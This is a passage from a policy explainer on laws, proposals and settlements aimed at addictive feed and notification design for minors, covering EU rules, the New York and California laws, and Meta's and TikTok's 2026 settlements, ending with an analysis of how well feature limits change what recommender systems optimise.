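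Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that certain other EU laws already cover. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface. The Commission could also add designs to a list of banned practices without passing a new law.

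A false countdown that hurries someone into buying shoes would be an easy case for a regulator. A notification that truthfully tells a user about another user's video is harder, even if the app sends it only to bring the user back. The regulator would have to show that the design manipulates the user or distorts an economic decision, and companies are likely to argue that opening a free app is not an economic decision.

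The proposal would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities now enforce most EU consumer law. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force, which is short, according to the blog, for a change affecting so many interfaces. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal by 12 November.

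### Should people switch features off, or switch them on?

Both sides of this dispute can agree that a teenager should be able to turn notifications off, but they disagree about what should happen if the teenager never opens the settings.

CERRE favours better user controls and says safer defaults should be considered, especially for minors. It also suggests device-wide controls that let people set limits on notifications and time spent once for all their apps, including competing ones, which no single app company can do.

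BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks in *Children protection online in the EU* (2025) for engagement-based recommendations to be off by default for minors. The European Parliament went further in a non-binding resolution in November 2025, calling for a ban on such systems for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

The case for defaults is that few people change them. The DSA already entitles users of very large platforms to a feed that isn't personalised, but a Commission official quoted by mitk.am said that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it. Many of the others may not know about the option, so the figure doesn't show that they prefer the personalised feed. Meta's figures on hidden like counts, described earlier, also show how much defaults affect what people use.

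The Commission's 2025 guidelines under the DSA make the same argument. According to CADE's *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act*, they advise platforms to disable notifications that may encourage constant use, because most users rarely change default settings. Better Internet for Kids' *Recommender systems and search features* adds that platforms should avoid relying too much on how long minors watch, and should let them reset their feeds completely. The guidelines advise platforms on how to comply with the DSA, while the KIDS Act would make some of these measures compulsory.

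In the earlier trials, silencing every notification made people more afraid of missing something, so a default that silenced only recommended posts at night would fit the evidence better. Teenagers could still turn the recommendations back on, which matters to people who think a general ban would take away something useful.

### State laws in New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, bar platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The laws use this term, broadly, for feeds that select posts using data about the user. Without that consent, both laws also restrict notifications at night, and California's restricts them during school hours too.

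NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In December 2024, a federal judge declined to block the rule on feeds before trial but blocked the limits on notifications. In September 2025, an appeals court also declined to block most of the law, including the rule on feeds, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. These were early rulings on whether California could enforce the law while the case continued. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules for that state's law in September 2025, and the law was to take effect 180 days after she finalised them.

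Congress has been considering a broader bill, also called the KIDS Act but unrelated to the EU's proposal. The House passed it in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, notes that the bill would require platforms to have reasonable policies against a list of harms. The Senate's related bill would instead give platforms a duty to prevent harm when they design features, and its list includes several mental health harms that the House left out.

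### Settlements instead of a verdict

In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had hidden the risks. Less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

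The settlement therefore tells us what Meta was willing to accept, but not whether a jury would have found that its design harmed children. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on using the apps between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift
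- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no display of the number of likes on minors' posts
- an option to use a feed that isn't personalised

An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can report to the attorneys general.

Some of the settlement's terms address the competition problem. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar measures, the daily limit falls from two hours to one. Meta's payments also rise as other companies join, so it pays less if it has to restrict teenagers while its rivals don't. This gives the states a way to tighten the rules across the industry, but none of the three companies had agreed when the settlement was announced.

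TikTok avoided a separate trial in September by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times.

### Which rules change the objective?

Most of these rules leave the ranking formula alone and restrict what surrounds it.

| Rule or demand | What the system optimises | Features it limits | Choices it gives people |
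|---|---|---|---|
| DSA findings on TikTok (preliminary) | No viewing time, more weight on explicit preferences | Infinite scroll, use without breaks | Easier controls |
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Safety and well-being first for minors | Endless feeds, notifications during sleeping hours | Minors can tune or reset the feed |
| New York and California laws | No required objective, but limits on personal data | Notifications at night | Parents can allow personalised feeds and notifications |
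| Meta's settlement | No reported change | Time, use at night, notifications at night and in school hours | Minors can choose a feed that isn't personalised |

The Digital Fairness Act's Article 10 also limits designs without setting an objective.

Limits on features are the easiest to check, since anyone with a teenager's phone can see whether a notification arrives at 2am. But a system that still maximises visits will search for other ways to get them. The notification limits in the table mostly restrict when an app sends messages, not how many it sends during the rest of the day. If an app has ten messages for a teenager and three would have arrived at night, it can hold those three until morning and still send all ten.

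Restricting the use of personal data leaves a similar gap. A platform could comply by showing every teenager the posts with the most likes and comments that day. The feed would no longer show each teenager more and more of what had already held their attention, but it would still favor posts that provoke the strongest reactions.

A rule about the objective avoids these gaps if a regulator can enforce it. Enforcement is difficult because even published weights, such as X's, don't show what the live service does. To check whether a feed puts well-being first, an auditor would need access to the live system and to the experiments the company used to choose between versions. If those experiments measured only visits and viewing time, the company would have no evidence that it had complied.
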